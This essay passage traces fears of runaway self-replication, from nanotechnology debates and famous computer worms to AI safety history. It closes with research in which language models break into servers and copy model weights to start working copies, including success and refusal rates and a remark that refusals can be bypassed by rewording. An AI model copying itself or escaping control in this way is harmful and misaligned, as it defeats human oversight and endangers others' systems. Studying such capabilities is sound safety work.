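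The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, drafted guidelines for nanotechnology in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. Brown and Duguid note that the guidelines were modeled on the American rules for genetic engineering, which had grown out of the Asilomar meeting. The main guideline is that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making machines depend on a fuel or component that does not exist in nature.

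Kurzweil praised that rule, and also a design of Merkle's called the "broadcast architecture". Merkle's machine has a constructor, like von Neumann's, but no description of itself. It receives its instructions from a central computer, one step at a time, so it stops copying itself if the broadcast stops. Shoch and Hupp had also relied on outside control when they halted the Xerox worms with a message, but Merkle's design is safer than a stop command because the machine can't copy itself unless somebody keeps sending it instructions.

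Both measures are precautions against accidents and would not stop a person who wanted to do harm, since an attacker could put the description back. Following the guidelines did not require anyone to give anything up, because nobody could yet build the machines.

Robert Freitas's study of the limits on runaway replicators came out in the same month as Joy's essay and cites it at the start. Besides calculating heat and energy, Freitas recommended an immediate international ban on experiments with machines that could forage and copy themselves outside a laboratory. He exempted living organisms, which had their own rules, and computer simulations. The proposed ban was a narrower and more precise version of what Joy wanted. The study is the clearest case of research that responded directly to Joy, whereas the Foresight guidelines addressed the same fear before he wrote about it.

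### Smalley against Drexler

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could not work. A single machine that placed a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to place 6 × 10²³ of them, the number in 12 grams of carbon, so assemblers would be useless unless they could also build more assemblers. Smalley thought they could not build much of anything. Controlling a chemical reaction means controlling many atoms at once, he said, and there is no room for enough "fingers" to do this in so small a space. The atoms would also stick to the fingers.

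Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would hold reactive molecules in position and bring them together, and that the ribosomes in every living cell build proteins by guiding molecules into place. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between the two men on 1 December 2003. In it, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that nothing living makes steel or silicon crystals. He argued that machines that worked like cells could make only what cells make, and that Drexler had not explained the chemistry of machines that worked without water.

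Smalley had found a real gap in Drexler's argument, but "impossible" was too strong, since every bacterium is a self-replicating machine made of molecules. His objections cast doubt on a dry, rigid replicator that could consume everything. The dispute was also openly about fear. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and those around him of scaring children, and assured readers that there would be "no such monster" as the self-replicating nanobot. As a leading advocate of federal money for nanotechnology, he had a reason to calm such fears, though that has no bearing on whether his chemistry was right.

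### Congress asks about self-replicating machines

President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, in January 2000. According to Semiconductor Digest, it covered social and ethical questions from the start, so Joy cannot have caused their inclusion. These questions received little attention at first, and when the National Science Foundation invited proposals on them in 2001, it received few and funded none. For 2004 the programme planned to spend $40 million on social and educational questions and $60 million on the environment. These sums followed Joy's essay, but much of the environmental concern was that tiny particles might poison living things, which did not depend on a belief in self-copying robots.

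The House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) includes a background paper for a hearing on 9 April 2003. The paper summarises Joy's essay and credits it with energising the debate, but adds that many experts thought it better suited to science fiction. It also credits *Prey*, Michael Crichton's November 2002 novel about swarms of tiny evolving robots that hunt people, with bringing Joy's concerns to a wider public. The four witnesses at the hearing included Kurzweil and the president of the Foresight Institute.

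The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, called grey goo the most extravagant fear about nanotechnology and said he did not share it. He said he was more afraid that the debate itself would turn into goo. Other members did not want nanotechnology's supporters to lose the public's trust, as supporters of nuclear power and genetically modified crops had. One complained about groups demanding a halt to all nanotechnology research. Two Democrats, Brad Sherman and Chris Bell, then asked the committee to reserve 5 per cent of the money for studying social and ethical effects, the share that the Human Genome Project had used, according to the news report *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003).

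The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law on 3 December, two days after the exchange between Smalley and Drexler. It did not reserve the 5 per cent. It did suggest panels of ordinary citizens, which the political theorist Langdon Winner had proposed at the hearing, as NetFuture reported. It also ordered a single study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The topics included:

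- self-replicating machines and their release into the natural environment
- defensive technologies
- the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence

The act does not mention Joy or grey goo, but that list closely matches his essay. It is hard to say how much of it came from Joy, Crichton or the Foresight Institute, which had been lobbying on these questions for years. Congress did the opposite of what Joy had asked, authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years in the same act.

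### Drexler's retreat

In June 2004 Drexler himself argued that grey goo was the wrong thing to worry about. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published in the journal *Nanotechnology*, he and Chris Phoenix wrote that nobody needs free-moving replicators to manufacture things atom by atom. A desktop-sized factory could do it better, with tiny tools fixed in place like those on an assembly line. Such a factory might still make the parts of a second factory, so production could grow by doubling. But a tool that escaped from the line would be helpless, because it could not move about, find its own materials or run without a supply of power and instructions.

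Phoenix and Drexler played down the risk of an accident, but they accepted that someone might one day build a runaway replicator on purpose, though it would be difficult and pointless for any ordinary use. They thought governments should worry more about cheap and powerful new weapons. This moved Drexler closer to Joy's fear of malicious people and further from Joy's remark that a simple laboratory accident could end life on Earth.

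The paper addressed the fear directly. It followed Joy, Crichton and Smalley and was partly an attempt to repair the reputation of molecular manufacturing. The idea was not entirely new, since Drexler had described factories with fixed machinery in a technical book in 1992.

### What the National Academies would assess

The National Research Council, which had warned in 1991 about terrorists with keyboards, carried out the study that Congress had ordered. The study's *Statement of Task* repeats the act's list of topics, with self-replicating machines first. But in the preface to *A Matter of Size* (2006), the committee said that assessing the more futuristic topics, such as artificial intelligence and others popular in science fiction, would be "premature and speculative at best". It would deal with "real risks rather than perceived risks", mainly those to health, safety and the environment.

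The committee had good reason not to write safety standards for machines that nobody knew how to build. But calling the risk merely "perceived" was a judgment, and the committee had just said it was too early to make one. Joy's complaint about Pugwash was that experts start this kind of work only after the machines exist.

The committee was more thorough about whether anyone could build replicators. Congress had asked only about "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules settle into a pattern by themselves, as water molecules do in a snowflake. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the same review, the committee also considered Drexler's kind of manufacturing. The chapter explains that simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, so the chance of a serious mistake grows with the number of parts. If one placement in a million went wrong, a replicator of a billion atoms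 would contain about a thousand mistakes.

Drexler had proposed ways around this. The committee found that his arguments used accepted science, and it compared them to a 1903 paper by the Russian engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky on travelling into space by rocket. But nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps, and the tools to build the first machines did not exist. The committee concluded that nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or efficient such machines might be, and recommended funding experiments. It treated both sides more fairly than Smalley and Drexler had treated each other. Joy had expected the breakthrough by about 2020, but it had not happened by then.

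By the time of the review, Joy and Kurzweil had found a more immediate worry. In 2005 scientists rebuilt the influenza virus of 1918, which had killed about 50 million people, and an American government database published its full genetic code. In *A recipe for destruction*, an article for *The New York Times*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) objected that the code was in effect the design of a weapon of mass destruction. It is only about 13,000 letters long, so anyone could download it in a moment. The scientists hoped that publishing it would help others to recognise and resist the next dangerous strain. Turning the code back into a virus still required a specialised laboratory and skilled people, but the necessary technology already existed.

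## 2001 to 2026: the worms that came and the terrorism that did not

In 2000 Joy thought a runaway program could at worst disable machines or bring down a network. Over the next four years several worms did roughly that, much faster than Morris's had. On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers running Microsoft's web server software. The number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes at first, so it took most of a day for the worm to reach them all.

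### Slammer

Slammer, the next worm to set a speed record, began spreading just before 5:30 a.m. Greenwich time on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, worked out its speed from traffic that reached unused parts of the Internet. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected over 90 per cent of vulnerable computers, at least 75,000 in all. These ran Microsoft's database software, which had the same kind of flaw as the finger program in 1988. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier.

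Code Red had to open a connection to each address it tried and wait for an answer. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no answer, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its line allowed. The average was about 4,000 a second, each to a random address. There were about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and some 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, so each infected machine found new victims at this rate:

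4,000 × 75,000 ÷ 4,300,000,000 ≈ 0.07 a second

That is one every 14 seconds. Each infected machine began sending immediately, so the total should have doubled about every ten seconds, which is close to what the researchers measured. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes just over sixteen doublings, which would have taken less than two and a half minutes at the measured speed. The actual spread took longer because the worm's own traffic clogged the network.

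Many sites blocked Slammer's packets within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly everything it could. Three of the researchers had predicted such a worm the year before. Bradner (2003) recalls that their "Warhol worm" would hit most of its targets in well under an hour, possibly in less than 15 minutes. Bradner calls the forecast too conservative, though Slammer's ten minutes fits it quite well. The response teams set up after 1988 relied on experts telephoning one another, which was too slow to stop Slammer. Moore and his colleagues concluded, as Kephart had in the 1990s, that defences against fast worms would have to be automatic.

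Slammer contained no instructions to do damage, but its traffic disrupted other systems. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions disruption to the data-entry terminals of the 911 service in Bellevue, Washington, and to part of Bank of America's cash machine network. Airlines also cancelled flights. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told SDSC, a supercomputer centre in San Diego, that a slightly larger version could have erased its victims' hard drives.

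Slammer also reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio. According to NRC (2003), a notice from the American nuclear regulator, the company's firewall would have blocked the worm, but a consultant's line bypassed the firewall. The display that summarises the plant's safety readings was down for 4 hours 50 minutes, and the computer that monitors the plant was down for more than six hours. The systems that control and protect the reactor were unaffected, and the reactor had already been shut down for repairs for almost a year. Officials in the 1990s had imagined a program from the Internet getting inside a nuclear plant, but the main effect at Davis-Besse was extra work for the operators.

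In March 2004, the Witty worm infected about 12,000 computers, most of them within 45 minutes, and gradually overwrote the data on their disks with junk. All of them ran security software from the same company. The worm killed nobody, though it resembled the destructive version of the Morris worm that people had been warning about since 1988.

Worms of this type became rarer after 2004. In August of that year, Microsoft began turning on the Windows firewall by default, and it blocked most unsolicited packets. Criminals also found that they earned more from infections that nobody noticed.

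### Stuxnet

In June 2010 a security company in Belarus found Stuxnet, the first worm known to have wrecked machinery. Its target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no connection to the Internet, so the worm also travelled on USB sticks. It reached about 100,000 computers but did nothing on nearly all of them, because it was written to act only on the arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz, tall cylinders that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Stuxnet raised the frequency of their motors from the usual 1,064 cycles a second to 1,410, then weeks later dropped it to 2, and hid the changes from the operators. Around the end of 2009 Iran took out roughly 1,000 of its 9,000 or so centrifuges, and most analysts think Stuxnet had broken many of them.

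American journalists reported in 2012, citing officials, that the United States and Israel had built the worm. Neither government has acknowledged it.

Stuxnet shows that a rich state can overcome Smith's objections to viruses as weapons. Its developers knew the Natanz plant as well as an insider would, and the worm checked that it had reached its target before doing damage. But this enormous effort had only a modest result. Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz.

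Officials had talked most about an attack on a power grid, which the Eligible Receiver exercise had only simulated. A real one came on 23 December 2015, when intruders took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers.

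### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry, which began to spread on 12 May 2017, combined a worm with Popp's idea of making people pay for their own data. It broke into Windows using a method that the NSA had developed and kept secret until somebody stole it and published it that April. Microsoft had released a fix in March. The worm locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded $300 or more per computer.

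In England, WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care, and the government put the cost at £92 million. Researchers at Imperial College London later found no rise in deaths at the infected hospitals, though they called this a crude measure of harm. The damage could have been worse, but the worm contained what was in effect a stop command. Before locking any files, each copy tried to contact a nonsensical web address and quit if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher, registered the address for about ten dollars on the afternoon of the attack, before he knew what it did. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack.

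Six weeks later NotPetya did much more expensive damage. The attackers had broken into the company behind an accounting program that most businesses in Ukraine used, and on 27 June they sent the worm out through the program's updates. It displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could have unlocked the files. The Danish shipping company Maersk, which carried almost a fifth of the world's containers, lost nearly its whole network and had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Lorries queued outside its ports, and the company put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. Western governments blamed Russia's armed forces, although the worm had also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. Smith had correctly warned that a virus would infect friends as readily as enemies, but he had assumed that this would deter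 attackers.

None of these programs came from a terrorist group, and the governments that investigated the two costliest attributed them to states. In the 1990s, officials had expected weak enemies to take up computer attacks because they could not afford anything better.

### Why terrorists kept to bombs

By December 2026 nobody had documented a case in which a terrorist group killed someone through a computer attack. The closest case is probably that of Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo who in 2015 stole the personal details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials, including addresses, and gave them to the Islamic State, which published them as a list of people to kill. Killing anyone on the list would still have required a physical attack. An American court sentenced Ferizi to twenty years in prison.

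Criminals have come closer than terrorists to carrying out the deadly computer attacks that people feared. In June 2024 a gang locked the computers of a company that tests blood for several London hospitals. A year later, one of the hospital trusts said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. The attack wasn't terrorism, because the gang wanted money.

There are three common explanations for why the feared computer terrorism did not come. Bombs, guns and vehicles are cheap, and terrorists know how to use them. The effects of a computer attack are hard to predict and often look like an ordinary breakdown, which frightens people less. The skills to damage machinery through computers are held mainly by states, which have reasons for restraint that terrorists don't. All three explanations fit the cases above. Stuxnet needed a team with expert knowledge of one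 plant, and even Russia's officers could not keep the power off in Ukraine for a day.

In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a 2012 article in the *Christian Science Monitor*, the security analyst James Lewis said it was hard to think of any scenario in which a cyberattack would kill a lot of people. John Arquilla, who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, added that cyberspace had no "Battleship Row" where a single blow would cripple everything. Stewart Baker, a former NSA official, answered that it was wiser to judge enemies by what they could do than by what they intended. He said anyone who was good at spying through computers could also cause something that would feel like Pearl Harbor. NotPetya supports Baker on capability, since the attackers could get into thousands of companies at once, but it supports Lewis on deaths, since it did not kill a lot of people.

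Twenty-five years without a computer attack that killed large numbers of people is also weak evidence about rare events. If the chance of such an attack were 3 per cent a year, the chance of 25 years without one would be 0.97²⁵, or about 47 per cent, so the record is little help in distinguishing a 3 per cent risk from no risk. It is strong evidence against claims that such an attack was imminent, because at 20 per cent a year the chance of 25 years without one is only 0.4 per cent. The calculation assumes the same risk every year, although hospitals, ports and power companies depend on networks far more now than in 2001. It also covers only attacks that kill many people. The record is much stronger evidence about what terrorists prefer, since they have carried out thousands of bombings over the same years.

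### Lawson on panic and collapse

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Sean Lawson (2011), who later co-wrote the study of the Pearl Harbor comparison, instead assumes for the sake of argument that attackers could knock out a country's vital systems, and asks whether society would then fall apart.

He starts with aerial bombing. In the 1920s military writers such as Basil Liddell Hart argued, with little evidence, that a modern state was so interconnected that a sudden air attack would paralyse it. When New York lost power several times in the 1930s and nothing terrible followed, they replied that a deliberate attack would be different. Bombers then destroyed more cities in the Second World War than in any earlier conflict. Yet Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the war than before it, and governments imposed most wartime blackouts on their own countries. People rarely panicked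 or looted. Even in Hiroshima, survivors began rescue work within minutes, and by the next day some districts had electricity again and the city's banks were making payments.

Sociologists who studied later disasters found much the same. In August 2003 a power failure affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada, many of whom first suspected terrorists. It cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, but in New York strangers directed traffic, and crime did not rise. On 11 September 2001 nearly half a million people left lower Manhattan in an unplanned evacuation. Lawson concludes that if the real attacks did not bring down the economy or break the country's will, a "cyber-9/11" probably would not either.

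Comparisons with weapons of mass destruction continued after the 1990s, and he lists recent examples. A Hoover Institution report had warned of "eWMDs", and Pentagon documents referred to "weapons of mass disruption". In 2007, after floods of junk traffic had blocked Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries, the speaker of Estonia's parliament said she saw "the same thing" in a nuclear explosion and in what had happened to her country. A scientist at the NATO centre that later opened in Estonia described the attack's immediate effects as minimal or nonexistent.

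Lawson's evidence against panic is very good, but it doesn't settle how many people die in a blackout. He writes that few if any people died in the 2003 blackout, and the highest estimate he cites is eleven. In 2012 the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared death records and estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone, many of them from illness rather than accidents. That blackout happened in summer and lasted two days at most. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without power for days, and the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from cold. Society did not collapse in Texas either, but a long blackout in bad weather can evidently kill people who behave sensibly.

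Lawson also thought that doom scenarios and talk of war led governments to choose military answers, such as United States Cyber Command, to problems that were mostly crime, spying or protest. He wanted policy to aim at resilience, so that systems fail less badly and people can repair them locally. The switches that Ukrainian engineers closed by hand are a good example.

### The election of 2016

Lawson and Michael Middleton later argued that fear of an electronic Pearl Harbor had distracted the United States from Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. Their argument has some merit, because the Russian operation looked nothing like Pearl Harbor. In March 2016 the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign received an e-mail disguised as a security warning from Google. Russian military intelligence soon had his password and his messages, and WikiLeaks published the messages that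 autumn.

But Lawson and Middleton themselves mention in C4ISRNET that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress months before the attacks that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. The FBI had also telephoned the Democratic National Committee about Russian intruders in September 2015, but the technician who took the call wasn't sure that the caller was really from the FBI, and better metaphors would not have fixed that. A fixation on disaster may have affected where the money went, but much of the failure in 2016 came from poor communication and a stolen password.

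### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The largest scare since then concerned PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers published emergency fixes for two flaws, soon known together as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server. When PHP runs out of memory, it stops and jumps to its clean-up routine, which treats half-built data as complete. An attacker who arranges that data carefully can take control.

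According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), PHP's developers had noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it and they could not agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif, which was auditing PHP with the help of AI models, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) credits an OpenAI model, which is too simple. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), the consultant Daniel Card says that Calif used AI but a person chose where to look, starting from a similar bug found in 2004. The team that had to respond had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

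The developers had planned to release the fixes on 22 October. On 20 October, word of the flaw leaked with an exaggerated severity score, so they brought the release forward. Calif then published a video of the attack by mistake, and another company shipped patched software hours early, which gave attackers something to study.

The NSA advised anyone who could not install the repairs at once to go offline, and many did. The Straits Times' *Governments, companies take websites offline over PHP flaws* lists German federal sites, Finland's public web services, many Dutch hospital websites, the Port of Rotterdam, and parts of the BBC and Wikimedia. Most of these organizations described the shutdowns as a precaution and reported no break-in. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice. The defenders caused most of the disruption the public saw, as with the wartime blackouts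 in Lawson's account.

Mass attacks did not follow. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* reports that the first proven successful attacks, on 24 October, hit three decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy targets. In the most serious cases, which came later, attackers chose their targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks from 30 October on Check Point's security gateways, some of which used destructive tools. Other intruders broke into Palo Alto Networks firewalls and used one to enter a network affiliated with the American government, where they tried passwords on every user account. About three weeks after the repairs, ITPro counted millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

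The alarm can't be the whole reason there was no disaster, though defenders could say it was, as McAfee's supporters did after Michelangelo. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that in mid-November more than half of some 50 million exposed servers still had no fix. The difficulty of the attack probably mattered more. An intruder has to know how memory is laid out in the target's particular build of PHP, and probing for this tends to crash the program. Slammer's one packet worked on every vulnerable machine, whereas a worm built on PHP2Shell would have to handle a slightly different memory layout on each type of server.

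On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted to "Black October". For an ordinary information site, a day offline was a minor inconvenience that protected it against an attack nobody could yet assess. It is also too early to be sure that little happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that one form of the attack only reads a server's memory, which may contain other people's passwords, and runs no commands that an administrator could find afterwards. Thieves often wait weeks or months before selling or using stolen passwords.

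## 2000 to 2026: from robot takeover to research on AI safety

In January 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a nineteen-year-old American, predicted in *Re*, a reply to another subscriber on a mailing list, that nanotechnology researchers would naively publish their work and somebody would "reduce the Earth to grey goo", unless the threat of such a weapon set off a nuclear war first (Yudkowsky, 1999). He thought humanity's main hope was to build artificial intelligence before either happened, and the following year he helped found an institute to build it.

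### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky had grown up thinking of people who worried about technology as the enemy. In *Raised in Technophilia* (Read the Sequences), he dates his first doubt about this view to 1997 or 1998, during an argument over whether anyone could defend against Drexler's machines. Some enthusiasts said it would be easy. He found this absurd, because people could not even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every one and zero. He realized for the first time that the survival of intelligent life might be at stake, but he still planned to build AI as fast as possible, and now had another reason to hurry.

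One of the older fears had a documented but perverse influence. The danger of a free-living replicator of the kind Drexler described, which nobody has yet built, became an argument for rushing to build another imaginary machine.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Its name came from Vinge's word for runaway progress. According to MIRI, the institute's name since 2013, the founders assumed that greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality. Yudkowsky examined this assumption and decided it was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend.

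Intelligence in this sense is skill at reaching goals, and gaining skill does not give a system better goals, just as a chess program does not become more likely to let a child win as it improves. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore be very effective at pursuing the wrong thing. This danger does not require a rebellion like the one in *R.U.R.*, and is closer to Parnas's worry about missile defence, that a program may follow a faulty specification exactly.

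In its own history, MIRI attributes the change to Yudkowsky's thinking and does not mention Joy, whose essay appeared in the year the institute began. The institute also influenced the companies it later opposed. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and had been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI. By then the institute's leaders had lost confidence that research would solve alignment in time, and they now want all AI development to stop until someone solves it. Samuel Butler made a similar demand about machines in 1863, but he probably did not influence theirs.

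### The panel of 2008 and 2009

Few academic researchers took part in these arguments until 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), assembled a panel of leading figures. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said the field would eventually have to make some statement because so many people were worried about intelligent machines. The article names Good, Vinge and Joy among the sources of the idea. The old fears helped prompt the panel, mainly because Horvitz thought the field had to respond to them.

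The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed engineered bacteria in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009) admit in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they chose the site primarily because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", although they also liked the symbolism. They point out that the biologists had met during a moratorium in a fast-moving field, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing.

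The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, the Singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Its members thought the public, novelists and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the problems of systems already in use. They suggested telling people that the radical outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz told the newspaper that technologists were replacing religion and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, much as Geraci had argued. The panel still wanted more research on how to check the ways complex systems might behave, to reduce surprises.

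The group listed malicious software among the nearer problems. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they knew of no criminal use of AI so far, but that it was easy to imagine viruses and worms that were better at learning and reasoning and might study people, then act in secret. Researchers at the meeting already thought that some worms had reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence because nobody could exterminate them. Although the group distrusted stories about robots, it correctly expected self-replicating programs to become cleverer.

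Its reassurance about the long term has aged less well, partly because it relied on slow progress. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalls that the panel felt no great urgency because the warnings came from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, which he attributes mainly to machine perception starting to work. Stories of robot takeover had been available for decades without persuading these researchers, so the advances in perception seem to have mattered more.

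### An open letter, a principle and a sentence

In August 2014 the businessman Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". The following January the Future of Life Institute, a new group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a much calmer open letter calling for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want. Thousands of people signed it, including Musk, Stephen Hawking and both chairs of the sceptical panel. The accompanying research agenda covers jobs, law, privacy and security as well as loss of control, and cites the panel as an earlier effort of the same kind. Musk gave $10 million for research. Concern about dangerous AI plainly led to funding for some projects this time, whereas Moravec's predictions had no clear effect on research budgets.

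The same institute held a conference at Asilomar in January 2017 and drew up 23 principles. One requires strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It set no test for deciding when a system had come too close to such an increase. The principle covers both Good's intelligence explosion (quality) and the old fear of runaway copying (quantity). It resembles the Foresight Institute's 1999 rule against replicators that can copy themselves in the wild, but similar wording does not show that anyone borrowed it.

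The comparison with weapons of mass destruction became explicit on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it with hundreds of scientists and others, agreeing that the risk of extinction from AI deserves global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". MIRI's chief executive quotes the statement as one of several signs of a change that year, along with the release of ChatGPT and public warnings from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

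Hamre had grouped cyberattacks with nerve gas and nuclear weapons because the same weak enemies might use all of them. The signers of the 2023 statement compared AI with other dangers by how bad the worst outcome could be. They did not say how AI would kill everyone or how likely this was, so people who disagreed on both points could sign it. The statement is good evidence of what many experts feared, but it contains no argument that a sceptic could test.

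Scientists from China and the West drew on the nuclear precedent more directly when they met in Beijing in March 2024. In their joint statement, they recalled how cooperation between scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. The first of their "red lines" was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

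Critics thought all this distorted priorities. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied to a different open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. They argued that it dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm that AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. That June a *Nature* editorial called talk of doomsday a distraction from present risks. The AAAI panel had made the same complaint more gently.

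These critics were right that the harms were real and that a warning about extinction can make a product sound powerful. It is harder to establish whether the warnings took attention away from those harms, since public attention to AI is not a fixed amount. The two kinds of danger also overlap. An AI system that breaks into computers and copies itself, for example, is a present security problem and the first step in several stories about the end of the world.

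### Can a model copy itself?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of "weights", billions of numbers adjusted during training. To act on other computers, it also needs a "harness", ordinary software that passes the model's commands to a machine and returns the results. Copying both to a suitable computer produces a working copy of the whole system. A computer can both run the weights and duplicate them, as with von Neumann's description, and neither step requires understanding them.

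In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute tested AI models separately on four stages of replication: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up a copy, and keeping it running for a long time. They found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat but succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

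In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, combined the stages. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. The two Qwen models in this table, which are free to download, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models, whose weights are private, copied Qwen's instead.

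| Model | Refused the task | Working copy, when it did not refuse | Working copy, in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 runs | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 42 of 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
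| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 77 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

The 81 per cent that newspapers repeated therefore measures how often Claude Opus 4.6 could install somebody else's model, not how often it could replicate itself. The rise from 6 per cent in nine months is still striking, because installing a model on a captured machine was the step that earlier versions usually failed. The refusals offer little protection against a determined person, who could often get round them by describing the task differently.

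Air and colleagues also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada to start a chain of copies. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India, each using a different weakness. This took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped the chain. One run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would succeed. In a more controlled series with the larger Qwen model, copying succeeded in only 9 per cent of runs at the second step and 6 per cent at the third.

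Like any other worm, such a program would keep spreading only if each copy made more than one new copy on average. At a success rate of one in three, each copy would have to attack more than three machines like these, and at 19 per cent at least six. The researchers expect the main obstacle on the real Internet to be finding such machines, because a target needs a powerful graphics processor and few public servers have one. The test servers also had a single flaw that was easy to exploit, no defences, and login details that a real website would rarely expose.

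Size is another handicap. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times as much as Slammer. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins says that moving so much data is nothing like copying a small worm. He considers criminals who use AI to speed up familiar attacks the more realistic worry. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI projects at a business school, fairly describes the system as "a worm with a planner attached", though earlier worms had no planner.

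### The Toronto worm

In June 2026 *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, described a worm that generates a separate attack for each machine it reaches. Earlier worms, from Morris's to WannaCry, relied on a few methods chosen in advance, so repairing the flaws they used was enough to stop them. The new worm instead uses a free language model small enough to run on one graphics processor. The model examines a machine, proposes a plan, tries it, and revises the plan if it fails. Machines too weak to run the model send queries to captured machines that can. Because the worm doesn't depend on a company's service to run the model, no company could cut it off.

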